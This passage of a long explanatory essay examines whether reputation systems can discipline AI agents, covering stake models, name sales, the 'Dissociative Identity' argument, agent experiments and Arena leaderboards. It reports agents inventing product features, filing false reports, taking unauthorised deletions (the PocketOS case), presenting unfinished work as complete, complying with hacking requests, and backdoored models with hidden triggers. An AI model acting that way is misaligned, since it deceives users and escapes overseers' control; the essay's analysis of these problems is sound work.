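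Across the wider set of simulations, stealing generally paid at fewer reputations when stakes were larger or agents were more patient. But a larger stake can make stealing more attractive to a busy agent when tying up a dollar forever costs more than losing it once. At a discount factor of 0.95, that is the case if tying up the dollar costs more than 5 cents per period. In the slow-moving case, a larger stake never makes an honest agent start stealing, provided that honest work remains profitable after paying for the stake.

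Gatta and colleagues also compared two consequences of theft: keeping the old name with a damaged score, or having to start under a new one. They found that the forced restart generally deters more. For Friedman and Resnick, a new name lets an agent escape a bad reputation, but here a restart is the harsher penalty because an old name loses little after a theft. Suppose an agent has a level and maturity of 0.9, and each period's result counts for a tenth of the new score. After a theft with the worst possible feedback, it loses only about 5% of its business, while a new name would attract about 1% of what it had before. The agent would choose to keep the old name, so a forced restart deters only if someone can take that name away. Whitewashing becomes attractive when buyers react so strongly to a theft that the old name is worth less than a new one.

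Gatta and colleagues also model agents that never steal but choose how much effort to put into their work. These agents put in less effort when the stake is larger, because tying up money makes the extra business from a better score less profitable. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. Agents also put in less effort as their score rises, since they have less left to gain, and more as their record matures. The paper proves only the direction of these effects, and the model has not yet been tested on data from real agent markets.

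### Selling the name

An owner who no longer wants a good name can sell it. Under the ERC-8004 specification, whoever owns an agent's token owns the agent and can transfer it. A transfer clears the address for receiving payments, but the ratings stay with the agent's number. The new owner can then run different software under that number.

Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled a market in which a firm's only asset is its name and customers do not see when the name changes hands. He found that firms always trade names, and that there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, explain that incompetent newcomers have more reason to buy a good name because they cannot build a reputation through their own work, as competent ones can. A name's record still carries some information, since in Tadelis's *Firm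 Reputation with Hidden Information* (2001) the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

At a discount factor of 0.95, an honest buyer would pay up to $1,000 for the example agent's name, which attracts $1,000 of business per period. A thief who planned to steal once and leave would pay up to $500. With the 10% risk of obsolescence, the honest buyer's limit drops to $345, so the thief would outbid them. This happens under the same condition that tempts an owner to exploit a good reputation.

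Hakenes and Peitz found a more hopeful result for sales that customers can see. Their example is the sale of a German doctor's practice, where patients notice the new doctor. Good doctors outbid bad ones for practices with many profitable patients, because a bad doctor would soon lose those patients. This result depends on patients who return and who know only their own doctor's quality. But everyone can see the ratings on a public registry, as in Tadelis's model, and an agent's next customer may never have used it before.

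Transfers on ERC-8004 are public, so a careful customer could discount ratings from before the last sale. Another Ethereum proposal, ERC-8217, would make such sales harder to notice. It ties an agent's identity to another digital token, such as a collectible character, and whoever buys that token gains control of the agent. The ERC-8004 ownership record doesn't change when the token is sold, so a customer would have to know to check the token's own history.

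Banning sales would also have a drawback. An owner about to close down has no future business to lose, so in the earlier example reputation deters only a take of 1. If the owner could sell an unblemished name for 15 in the next period, reputation would deter a take of up to 15.25. Tadelis's *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* makes this argument for people nearing retirement, and adds that the benefits can shrink if customers see the sale. Other models are less favourable to sales. Filipovich (2000) found that trade in names does not improve the quality on offer and can make it worse. In *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (2008), high-quality owners are more likely to find a buyer when they retire, but they earn less from their reputations while they work.

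### Whose profit?

All these models require someone who collects the fee, owns the stake and cares about next period's income. Gatta and colleagues treat "the agent or the entity controlling it" as one decision-maker. With today's agents, the decision-maker is usually the operator, who receives the money, pays for computing and testing, and decides whether to retire a name. In that case, Gatta and colleagues' model fits an operator who builds up an agent's reputation in order to rob its customers.

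The model follows one name at a time, but an operator may run many agents. Someone with ten names, each attracting $1,000 of business, could steal under one and keep using the other nine. If customers could link the names, the same theft would endanger the income from all ten. Even allowing for the risk of obsolescence, that income would be worth about $3,450, compared with the $500 gained from the theft.

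It fits less well when nobody chose the misconduct, as at PocketOS and perhaps in the matplotlib case. In Gatta and colleagues' model, effort improves an agent's score but doesn't affect the chance of losing the stake, because only deliberate theft triggers a forfeit. If accidents also triggered one, an operator with $357 at stake would save about $7 on average by taking precautions that cut the chance of an accident from 3% to 1%. Precautions costing $5 would then be worth buying just to protect the stake, so a larger stake could lead to more care instead of less.

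## The argument that AI agents cannot support a reputation at all

Expensive identities could in principle prevent whitewashing. But Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that even with costly, permanent names, language-model agents would lack too much of what a reputation depends on.

### The argument step by step

Hu and colleagues treat reputation as a loop in which an agent's conduct shapes its record, and the record shapes its later conduct by affecting who hires it next.

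1. The loop needs eight conditions. The rated party must keep its identity, behave consistently, deal with others repeatedly, remember what happened and find a bad reputation costly. Others must be able to observe its conduct and learn from its punishment, and a new identity must be expensive.
2. People roughly meet these conditions because each has one body, which persists, suffers and cannot be copied.
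3. Language-model agents have four features that break the conditions. Their parts are replaceable. Their persona changes with a few lines of instructions. Their memory is detachable, since the weights stay fixed while the agent works and anyone with access can wipe or edit its stored notes. Copies cost almost nothing.
4. A rating therefore fails to identify what will act next, predict its conduct or reform it, and people who rely on the rating will trust agents too much.
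5. Governance should rely on constraints and monitoring set up in advance.

The title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states. Courts have never settled whether to hold each state or the whole person responsible, and Hu and colleagues consider agents a harder case because they lack even a shared body. The analogy concerns guilt and punishment, so it is less relevant to whether an agent's record can predict its behavior.

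### The container and the configuration

An account number, web address or blockchain wallet identifies what Hu and colleagues call the container, but an agent's behaviour comes from the configuration inside it. Other researchers have proposed identifiers for agents modelled on aircraft tail numbers. An airframe changes slowly, and modifications leave traces and require a new certificate, whereas an operator can rewrite an agent's instructions overnight without any outward sign.

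This lets a dishonest operator keep a good name and replace what runs under it, instead of whitewashing. Hu and colleagues also describe "fork laundering", in which someone trains a copy on a trusted agent's answers and then runs an altered version under another name. That seems less dangerous for a public registry, where the copy would start with an empty record.

The more likely a swap is, the more it weakens a record. If there is a 5% chance that the operator has replaced the configuration since the last rating, and the replacement would fail one task in ten, the next task has at least a 0.5% chance of failing (0.05 × 0.10), however long and clean the record is. That risk would be alarming for an agent that can delete databases but tolerable for one that drafts product descriptions.

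### Which conditions matter for prediction?

Hu and colleagues treat all eight conditions as necessary for the whole loop. But prediction and discipline require different conditions, and sometimes different parties must meet them.

| Condition | For prediction | For discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | The same configuration must still be running | Whoever bears the loss must still be there |
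| Consistent behaviour | Needed | Helps, since customers leave if they expect a repeat |
| Repeated dealings | Enough past tasks to form a record | Future business to lose |
| Memory | Customers need the record | Whoever bears the loss must also know of it |
| Observable conduct | Needed | Needed |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | Not needed | Needed in whoever can take more care |
| Costly identities | Protect against fake ratings | Protect against whitewashing |
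| Learning from others' punishment | Not needed | Extends deterrence to others |

The main threat to predicting an agent's behavior from its record is that its parts can be replaced. A changeable persona is partly the same problem, because new instructions change the agent's configuration. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that assigning a persona can make a model's output up to six times as toxic. They also cite evidence of drift within a conversation, which is about seven times faster in therapy-like and philosophical exchanges. Drift is harder to deal with because it happens without anyone changing a setting. But if an agent's next customers resemble its previous ones, its record already includes the average effect of drift.

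The claim that an agent's character is a role is based partly on Anthropic's *persona selection model*. On that account, training after the initial learning from text refines one "Assistant" character without fundamentally changing its nature. This is also a reason to expect some consistency, since every copy of a model version starts from the same character.

Reputation is less able to discipline an agent whose memory can be removed, but it can predict that agent's behavior just as well. If the agent's weights cannot learn from punishment, they also cannot change between jobs. Free copying makes it easier to fake ratings and to escape a bad record under a new identity, but it also lets thousands of customers test the same weights and pool their results.

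The hardest case for prediction is an agent that behaves well on small jobs and badly on a large one. Hu and colleagues point to models that researchers trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared, and that still did so after safety training. One operator's 200 clean tasks are almost no evidence that an agent has no hidden trigger, and a pooled record helps only if another operator has already hit the trigger. An agent can also build up a record quickly on trivial tasks, though giving small jobs less weight would help with that.

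Hu and colleagues say these features leave reliance on statistical regularities "degraded", which is a weaker claim than their conclusion that reputation is structurally inapplicable.

### Who has to feel the penalty?

The obvious objection to the point about discipline is that companies have no bodies either, and their reputations work. Hu and colleagues reply that a company's reputation ultimately rests on people, because shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. The reply is right, but it undercuts their second premise. If a company can be sensitive to penalties through its owners, so can an agent. The operator can be the one with future business to lose, as in the model by Gatta and colleagues. A developer that loses customers when its model misbehaves has a similar motive.

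Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator responsible works today when the operator can be identified. They expect this to fail in two stages. First, as agents delegate to other agents, the human at the start of the chain becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame despite having had little control. Later, there may be no human in charge, as with agents started by other agents, agents that nobody has switched off, and blockchain programs that control their own wallets and pay for their own computing.

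The first stage weakens the case for blaming the person who gave the original order, but others could still have prevented the harm. In the PocketOS case, the hosting firm could add an undo period regardless of what the agent's user understood. Long chains make it harder to identify the party who could have prevented the harm, so a smaller share of misconduct is recorded against the right party.

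An agent with no principal has no one to borrow sensitivity from, so the reply succeeds on that point. Customers can still use ratings to avoid such an agent, and if they all did, one that pays for its own computing would run out of money. That would remove a bad agent whether or not it felt anything, unless it could return under a new name. Hu and colleagues give examples of ownerless agents but don't estimate how common they are. The matplotlib case shows a more ordinary problem, because that agent had an operator who stayed anonymous.

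### Experiments in which reputation worked

Several experiments have tested whether reputation changes the behaviour of language-model agents. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, had 20 GPT-4o mini agents play three games. The first was a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game Friedman and Resnick used. In the second, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and in the third, whether to honour a deal with an investor. With the researchers' system, RepuNet, agents assessed themselves and each other in writing, passed on gossip and chose whom to deal with again. The table gives average cooperation over the last five rounds of five runs.

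| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Some of this effect may come from the instructions, because asking an agent to assess its own reputation may prompt it to cooperate even if a bad reputation would have no consequences for it.

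In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested incentives more directly. In their main game, a donor can give up an amount c to give a partner a larger benefit b. No pair meets twice, and donors become recipients in the next round. If others help only those with a good reputation, a donor who gives loses c now and gains b one round later. With a discount factor γ, giving is worthwhile when γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. If c is 1 and b is 5, a discount factor of 0.2 is enough.

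Without gossip, six of the eight models never gave anything, and the other two gave 8% and 36% of the time. When recipients could tell everyone how a donor had behaved, giving rose to between 60% and 100%. Giving generally increased with the discount factor, especially among models built for step-by-step reasoning. In games with a known last round, where theory predicts no giving, most of these reasoning models gave little even with gossip. Agents also increasingly refused to help a player who never gave.

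The results are less encouraging in markets. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), GPT-5.1 agents played both customers and experts, and the experts could sell unnecessary or inadequate treatment. Letting customers recognise experts over 16 rounds had small and inconsistent effects on fraud. Customers looked mainly at prices and did not discipline dishonest experts. But each customer knew only its own dealings and everyone knew when the game would end, so in theory reputation would have no benefit among purely selfish players.

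*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an agent responds to a sanction. Its agents wrote product listings and often invented features, even when instructed to be honest. A penalty that cut a seller's rating and sales after complaints barely changed how much the agents invented. They invented much less only when, after the rating fell, they also received a note to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider what they had done. Compared with agents that received a neutral note and no penalty, the share of invented claims fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Unless the lesson stayed in memory, the agents went back to inventing features once their ratings recovered.

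This partly supports Hu and colleagues, since the loss alone did little. But fixed weights did not stop agents from responding once the operator's software showed them the loss. Yang and colleagues call the result self-interested honesty, which may be too strong, because agents shown the note every round became more honest even when lying carried no penalty. The penalty also protected buyers regardless of what the agents learned, because low-rated sellers sold less.

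Exclusion can work in the same way. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report each other for breaking rules in three simulated settings. When a single report was enough to expel an agent, bad agents filed false reports against competitors, and in two settings good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. The best alternative tracked each agent's reliability over time and punished repeated false reports more heavily. It wrongly expelled half as many good agents while catching the same share of bad ones.

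All these experiments hold identity fixed. RepuNet files each assessment under an agent's ID and name, and nobody secretly replaces the model behind them. Agents that Ye and Steinhardt's system expels cannot come back. Hu and colleagues rightly raise this objection to RepuNet. The experiments provide no evidence about open markets where operators can swap configurations, but they do count against the claim that reputation needs a body, because none of these agents had one.

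### Constraints instead of ratings

Hu and colleagues propose replacing reputation with three mechanisms. Configuration binding cryptographically ties an agent's identity to its model, instructions, tools and memory. Monitoring compares the agent's actions with a declared specification as it works, and automatic intervention restricts or stops the agent when it departs from that specification.

Such constraints suit harms that someone can describe beforehand. An undo period would have protected PocketOS from a careless agent, whatever the agent's reputation. The constraints are less help in choosing between two agents that both follow the rules when one does better work. Buyers would also need some way to judge who writes good specifications and runs reliable monitors.

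Under configuration binding, a change to any part of the configuration would trigger a new evaluation and a "reputation reset". A reset only makes sense if the unchanged configuration had a reputation worth keeping, so in practice the proposal moves the record from the container to the configuration.

### Resetting the record

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a similar reset, in which replacing the model behind an unchanged listing cancels earlier evidence and forces new checks. *AgentHub* (2025) describes a registry that stores each version of an agent's description under a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The fingerprint shows that nobody has altered the description, but not that the running agent matches it.

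Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) address that question in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* with a system called BAID, which computes an agent's identity from its program, its configuration, the responsible user and a random number. Each update adds a signed link to the previous version. In one set of tests, proving that an agent ran as registered took 39 to 48 seconds, and checking the proof took less than a tenth of a second. Producing a proof took about three minutes when the final step contained 16 kilobytes of data. Proving every step of a language model's reasoning still takes too much computation for routine use, so the strongest proofs would be reserved for disputes. An operator who rents a model over the internet also can't fingerprint its weights and must rely on the developer to report any change.

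If any change to an agent clears its record, an operator can escape bad ratings by altering one word of the instructions. A safer rule would cancel praise after a change but keep complaints until new tests showed that the fault was gone. BAID's chain of versions would make this possible by linking each version to its predecessor and to the same user.

### How large a change must be to count

Resetting an agent's reputation whenever it changes also leaves little evidence about each version. An agent that completes 200 tasks a month and changes weekly has about 50 tasks per version. Even if all 50 succeed, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 5.8%, compared with 1.5% for 200 successes. If any change counts as a new configuration, an agent that saves notes after every job would have a new one each time. Hu and colleagues call this the granularity problem and do not resolve it.

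The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much an agent's behavior will change. Ye and Steinhardt trained a model further on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to the settings in their experiment. In those settings, the model then broke the rules more often than a version trained on good examples, and in two of them it filed more false reports. Correcting a spelling mistake in an agent's instructions would probably change nothing a customer could notice.

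The alternative is to test behaviour, which takes many tasks. An operator would need to run about 2,300 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that the failure rate had doubled from 1% to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test could still miss a failure that only a rare input triggers.

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, avoid deciding which changes matter. In their system, Cairn, the weight of every rating halves every three days. An agent that receives one rating a day therefore never has the equivalent of more than about five fresh ratings, which is too few to rule out even high failure rates. Bad ratings fade too, so after twelve days, twenty ratings of zero count for little more than one fresh rating. In simulations, agents that Cairn had identified as unreliable lost most of their work, but they gradually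 came back into use as the evidence faded and had to be identified again.

Research suggests that what counts as "the same" AI depends on the purpose. Douglas and colleagues (2026) distinguish the instance, the weights, the persona and the whole system around the model. According to Hu and colleagues, changing which of these a model treats as itself altered its behaviour in experiments as much as changing its goals did. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, propose scores that separate talking like a stable self from being organised like one. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) distinguishes what kind of self a system has from how many systems have it, so two systems could share one functional self and still be separate candidates for moral concern. A similar distinction is useful for reputation, because two copies of an agent may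 be alike enough to share a record for prediction, while each operator bears its own losses for how it uses its copy.

### Scoring the parts

A forum post, *The wrapper problem*, proposes rating the components instead of the assembled agent. Each model and tool would build up its own score for each kind of work, across all the agents that use it. A new agent would inherit an expected score from its parts and get credit or blame only for performing better or worse than expected. Agents built from proven parts would not have to start without a reputation, and toolmakers would learn whether their tools worked.

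The post identifies three unsolved problems. The first is how to divide credit among an agent's parts. Suppose a model alone finds 50% of the faults in a program, a checking tool alone finds 40%, and together they find 80%. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, averages what each part adds over every order of assembly. The model adds 50 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so it gets 45, and the tool gets 35. With seven parts there are 128 combinations to test. One reply suggests a way to estimate the surrounding software's contribution with fewer tests, which is to keep the model and tools fixed and vary only the software on the same tasks.

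Operators can also lie about which parts they use, unless someone verifies the logs. Since tools contain other tools, somebody must decide how many layers to rate. Another reply is to keep a score for the whole agent alongside the scores for its parts. Cairn already rates tools, data sources and agents separately, although its tool and data-source records held only 933 ratings of 218 entries when Chard and colleagues tested its search.

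The whole agent also needs a score, because its parts can fail in combination even if each has a good record elsewhere. At PocketOS, the token was harmless until an agent found it, and the lack of an undo period for deletions mattered less when only careful people could make them.

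## Rating models: public leaderboards and inflated scores

The model has the longest public record of any part of an agent, because everyone who uses it can add to that record. The best-known ranking of models is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two models without knowing which is which. It began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores. Developers therefore have a strong reason to improve whatever wins votes.

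### From votes to a score

A visitor types a prompt and two models answer it. The visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns the models' names. Blind voting makes it harder to give fake praise than on ERC-8004, though a determined voter may recognise a model by its style.

A simple count of wins would favour a model that had met weak opponents. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used in sports. It gives each model a score R and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores. On the usual scale, borrowed from chess,

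P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If A has a score of 1,300 and B has 1,200, the exponent is −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. A should then win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes that pick a winner. Arena's software sets the scores to the values that make the actual votes most likely. Voters don't have to compare every pair of models. If B also wins 64% of its votes against C, the method puts C at about 1,100 and predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time.

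Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's current policy, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model goes on the leaderboard. With that many votes against equally strong opponents, a model's score has a margin of error of about 22 points, or 3 percentage points in its share of wins. By comparison, the typical rated agent on Base had four ratings.

### Publishing the best of many scores

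Singh and colleagues drew on two million of these comparisons, or battles, to audit 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers could test several unreleased variants of a model at once, see the scores privately and publish only the one they liked. The researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found none from academic labs.

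Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are identical. Suppose two copies of a model have a true score of 1,200, but each is equally likely to score 1,190 or 1,210. A single copy scores 1,200 on average. The better of the two scores 1,210 unless both score 1,190, so its average is 1,205. With ten copies, the best score is almost always 1,210.

The table repeats the calculation with the amount of chance variation that Arena's votes would produce against equally strong opponents.

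| Identical variants tested | Expected inflation of the best score, 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where several of them work. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different candidates for a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

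Arena replied that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity. By its own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table. It also objected to a simulation in the paper whose results depend on how widely the researchers assumed scores would vary. The paper is inconsistent about the simulated gain, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena's figure is the better guide to the effect of chance alone.

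Arena also correctly pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error. But a developer can still exploit such chance differences by choosing the higher score.

The inflation fades as new votes come in. If the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants is rated 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes after release reduce the error to about 7 points. Counting only votes cast after release would remove the error.

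But when variants differ, as they usually do, part of the gain is real. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. After 1,000 votes each, the top-scoring variant would appear about 46 points better than the average one, and about 35 of those points would remain with further voting. Arena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model. But the real gain is in how often voters prefer the model, which may not be what an operator needs from an agent.

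Developers also learn from the votes, and some get far more data than others. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data on Arena and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. A developer that hosts its own model sees every prompt sent to it, but one whose model runs on someone else's servers may have to request the data and can get only 20% of it.

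The researchers tested how much such data helps by training models on mixtures with different shares of it. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It did little to improve performance on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show how human votes would change. The experiment still suggests that a developer can train for the leaderboard without making its model better at much else.

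### The model that nobody could download

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, a version that Meta had labelled "experimental" had taken second place on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many users assumed that it was the model they could download, but they soon noticed that the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled answers. Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles and said that Meta appeared to have optimised the experimental version for human approval.

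The score may have accurately measured the experimental version, but customers applied it to a different set of weights with the same name, and more votes would not have corrected that error.

Arena has since tightened its rules. A developer that wants a published score before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. Arena removes the model if the versions differ, or if the developer withdraws access within 30 days. If a model collected its votes anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, while only 47 were officially retired.

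But developers may still test as many private variants as Arena has capacity for, and withdraw them before their scores stabilize. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, such as to three at a time per developer, but the policy does neither. It makes the published score more likely to belong to the released model, but outsiders still can't tell how many variants the developer tested to get that score.

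### Why marketplace ratings rise

Scores can also mislead because of *rating inflation*, in which raters become more generous and scores rise without a matching rise in quality. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen substantially in five online marketplaces. Their most detailed data covered more than five million transactions over at least ten years in a market for freelance work.

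Ratings might have risen because buyers were happier, for instance after bad sellers left. To distinguish this from falling standards, the researchers compared the scores with the comments buyers wrote beside them. If a comment like "good work, slightly late" used to come with four stars and now comes with five, standards have fallen. If the comments have become warmer, buyers are probably more satisfied.

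An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards. This kind of comparison gives a minimum because comments can also become inflated, which would make some of the inflation look like greater satisfaction.

Filippas and colleagues argue that raters feel pressure to leave above-average scores because a bad rating harms the seller and they don't want to cause that harm. How harmful a score is depends on how future customers interpret it, and those customers compare it with other sellers' scores.

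Suppose that 60% of buyers give five stars, 30% give four and 10% give two. The average is 4.4, so a four is slightly below average. If half of the buyers who would have given four stars give five out of pity, the average rises to 4.55. A four is now further below average, so the remaining buyers have more reason to avoid giving one. Once all of them give five, the average is 4.7 and nobody can use the ratings to distinguish excellent sellers from good ones, even after subtracting 0.3 from every score.

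The freelance market also provided a more direct test when it introduced a new kind of feedback. Filippas and colleagues report that buyers were candid while their feedback was private, but scores began to inflate when the platform made it public. The change matters because private criticism could not cause a seller to lose future work.

### Does this happen to models?

Blind paired votes remove most of this pressure. Voters don't know which developer's model they are judging, and no developer can plead with them or retaliate. Leniency toward every model would not raise the scores either, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 50 points to every model would not change any predicted vote. When the top score rises over the years, it is because new models beat old ones.

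Voters on Arena have become harsher. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. For the same pair, the share of votes marking both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base averaging 17.1%. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's win rate showed no trend in 2024.

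The same voters became stricter over time, so a change in who was voting cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers identified voters by network address, which several people may share. They also could not see the text of the prompts, though the rise persisted after they accounted for language, difficulty and other recorded features. They interpret it as people raising their standards as AI improved. A typical model from August 2024 would have beaten one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, a lead of about 220 points. Across the whole site, however, voters marked both answers as bad about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%).

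An absolute rating can therefore drift in either direction, depending on who suffers from a harsh verdict. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by comparing each model with other unchanged models that voters judged in the same month, which reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. A similar correction could help a marketplace for agents if the marketplace kept some agents unchanged as a reference.

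The pressure to give kind ratings could return wherever clients rate agents under their own names and expect to deal with the operators again. Organisations that run leaderboards could also face this pressure. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. A company that sells evaluations to the industry it ranks may lose business if it offends large developers, although there is no evidence that this has changed any scores.

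Developers can also inflate relative ratings by testing several variants of a model and publishing only the highest-scoring one. The ratings of all models cannot rise together, but one developer can gain 22 unearned points this way and overtake competitors that published their first attempt.

### Rating agents at work

An answer that pleases a reader in a chat is weak evidence of how a model will behave with access to files and passwords. In June 2026 Arena began ranking models by how they perform as agents, using jobs that visitors bring to the site. It assigns the model at random and, in each session, records whether the user approves the result, praises or complains, and accepts corrections, and whether the agent recovers from errors or tries to use tools that don't exist.

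Random assignment matters because users with hard jobs might otherwise choose the strongest models and lower those models' average scores. With it, a difference in results between one model's sessions and the others' can be attributed to the model. This is a practical version of the proposal to score an agent's parts separately. For the first rankings, Arena varied only the main model, the one that selects which tools to call, but it plans to vary instructions, tools and surrounding software too.

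Approvals and complaints are absolute judgements, so users' rising standards could affect them. Comparing models over the same period should remove most of that effect.

Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows how much the effort setting can change a model's score. On November 22, 2026, it covered more than a million sessions and had 69 entries, some of them for the same model at different levels of effort. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1,329 at its highest effort and 1,244 one level down, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,315 at that lower level. An operator who chose Opus but lowered the effort to save money could therefore get worse results than one who ran Sonnet at its highest effort. Operators have good reason to economise, since the median cost of a task at the highest setting was $8.38 with Sonnet and $33.11 with Fable.

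Arena now rates conduct as well. According to its *Product Changelog* (2026), Arena introduced an Alignment Index on October 8 that measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. An agent that presents a partly finished job as complete would be an example of deceptive completion. The index has its own page and is not among the four signals behind the coding ranking, so a buyer who looks only at that ranking will not see whether the winner oversteps its permissions.

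In December Arena followed this with a leaderboard of how often agents comply with dangerous requests. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena picked 735 requests involving hacking, fraud or invasion of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request to 15 models with downloadable weights five times, in an environment without internet access, and had other models judge the results. The agents complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied least often, at 3.6%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash most often, at 44.2%.

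MiniMax's model complied with 68.3% of the requests at least once in five attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 44.2% chance of success, that figure would be about 95%. The model must therefore comply repeatedly with some requests and almost never with others, so its score depends partly on which requests the testers choose. When the agent began by using a tool, it complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it began by replying in words. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after taking an action.

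The first edition leaves out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which Arena intends to test next. It also measures whether a model helps a user do harm, whereas the agent at PocketOS did damage that its user never asked for.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) also rates models on their conduct. It tests 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, with several rounds of pressure in each conversation. Models that did well in one category tended to do well in others, which suggests that a model's conduct in one kind of situation helps predict its conduct in another.

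### Rare failures and unusual set-ups

Even when its scores aren't inflated, a conduct rating is less useful for rare misconduct. On Princeton's *Safety on GAIA*, a leaderboard that scores agents on safety separately from accuracy, the top nine agents all have a safety score of 1.00, though their accuracy ranges from 20% to 75%. Accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for a safety score, but the safety score doesn't distinguish between these nine agents.

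Suppose a model deletes something it shouldn't once in 10,000 sessions. Arena's coding ranking averages about 15,400 sessions per entry, so one would expect one or two such deletions, with a 21% chance of none. Even if each deletion counted as a failed task, the model's success rate would fall by only 0.01 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 0.4 points. An index of unauthorised actions could count deletions separately, so that they aren't hidden among the successful tasks, but one or two cases per model would be too few to distinguish this model from one that makes such deletions half as often.

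Researchers can find rare misconduct faster by constructing situations in which agents might misbehave and observing what they do, as Anthropic (2026) did in the summer of 2026. Because the researchers chose situations likely to cause trouble, the results show what a model is capable of but not how often it will misbehave for an ordinary customer.

How often a model misbehaves also depends on the operator's set-up, so an average over many set-ups can rank models in the wrong order for a particular operator. Suppose model A takes an unauthorised action in 1% of the sessions where it can reach a powerful access token, and never otherwise. Model B takes one in 0.1% of all sessions, whether or not it can reach a token. If 5% of the sessions on a leaderboard contain such a token, A's overall rate is 0.05% and B's is 0.1%, so A ranks as the safer model. But an operator who leaves a token within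 reach, as PocketOS did, would see ten times as many unauthorised actions from A as from B.

Arena's plan to vary tools and instructions at random could expose some of these differences if Arena reports each model's results for each set-up as well as the average. The tests would still cover only the set-ups that Arena is willing to try with its users' work. Users have been able to connect their own GitHub repositories since August 2026, and their email, files and calendars since October. These connections bring the test closer to real use and give an agent more to damage. An operator has to run its own tests for permissions that Arena's agents never receive.

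## When the model changes and its name does not

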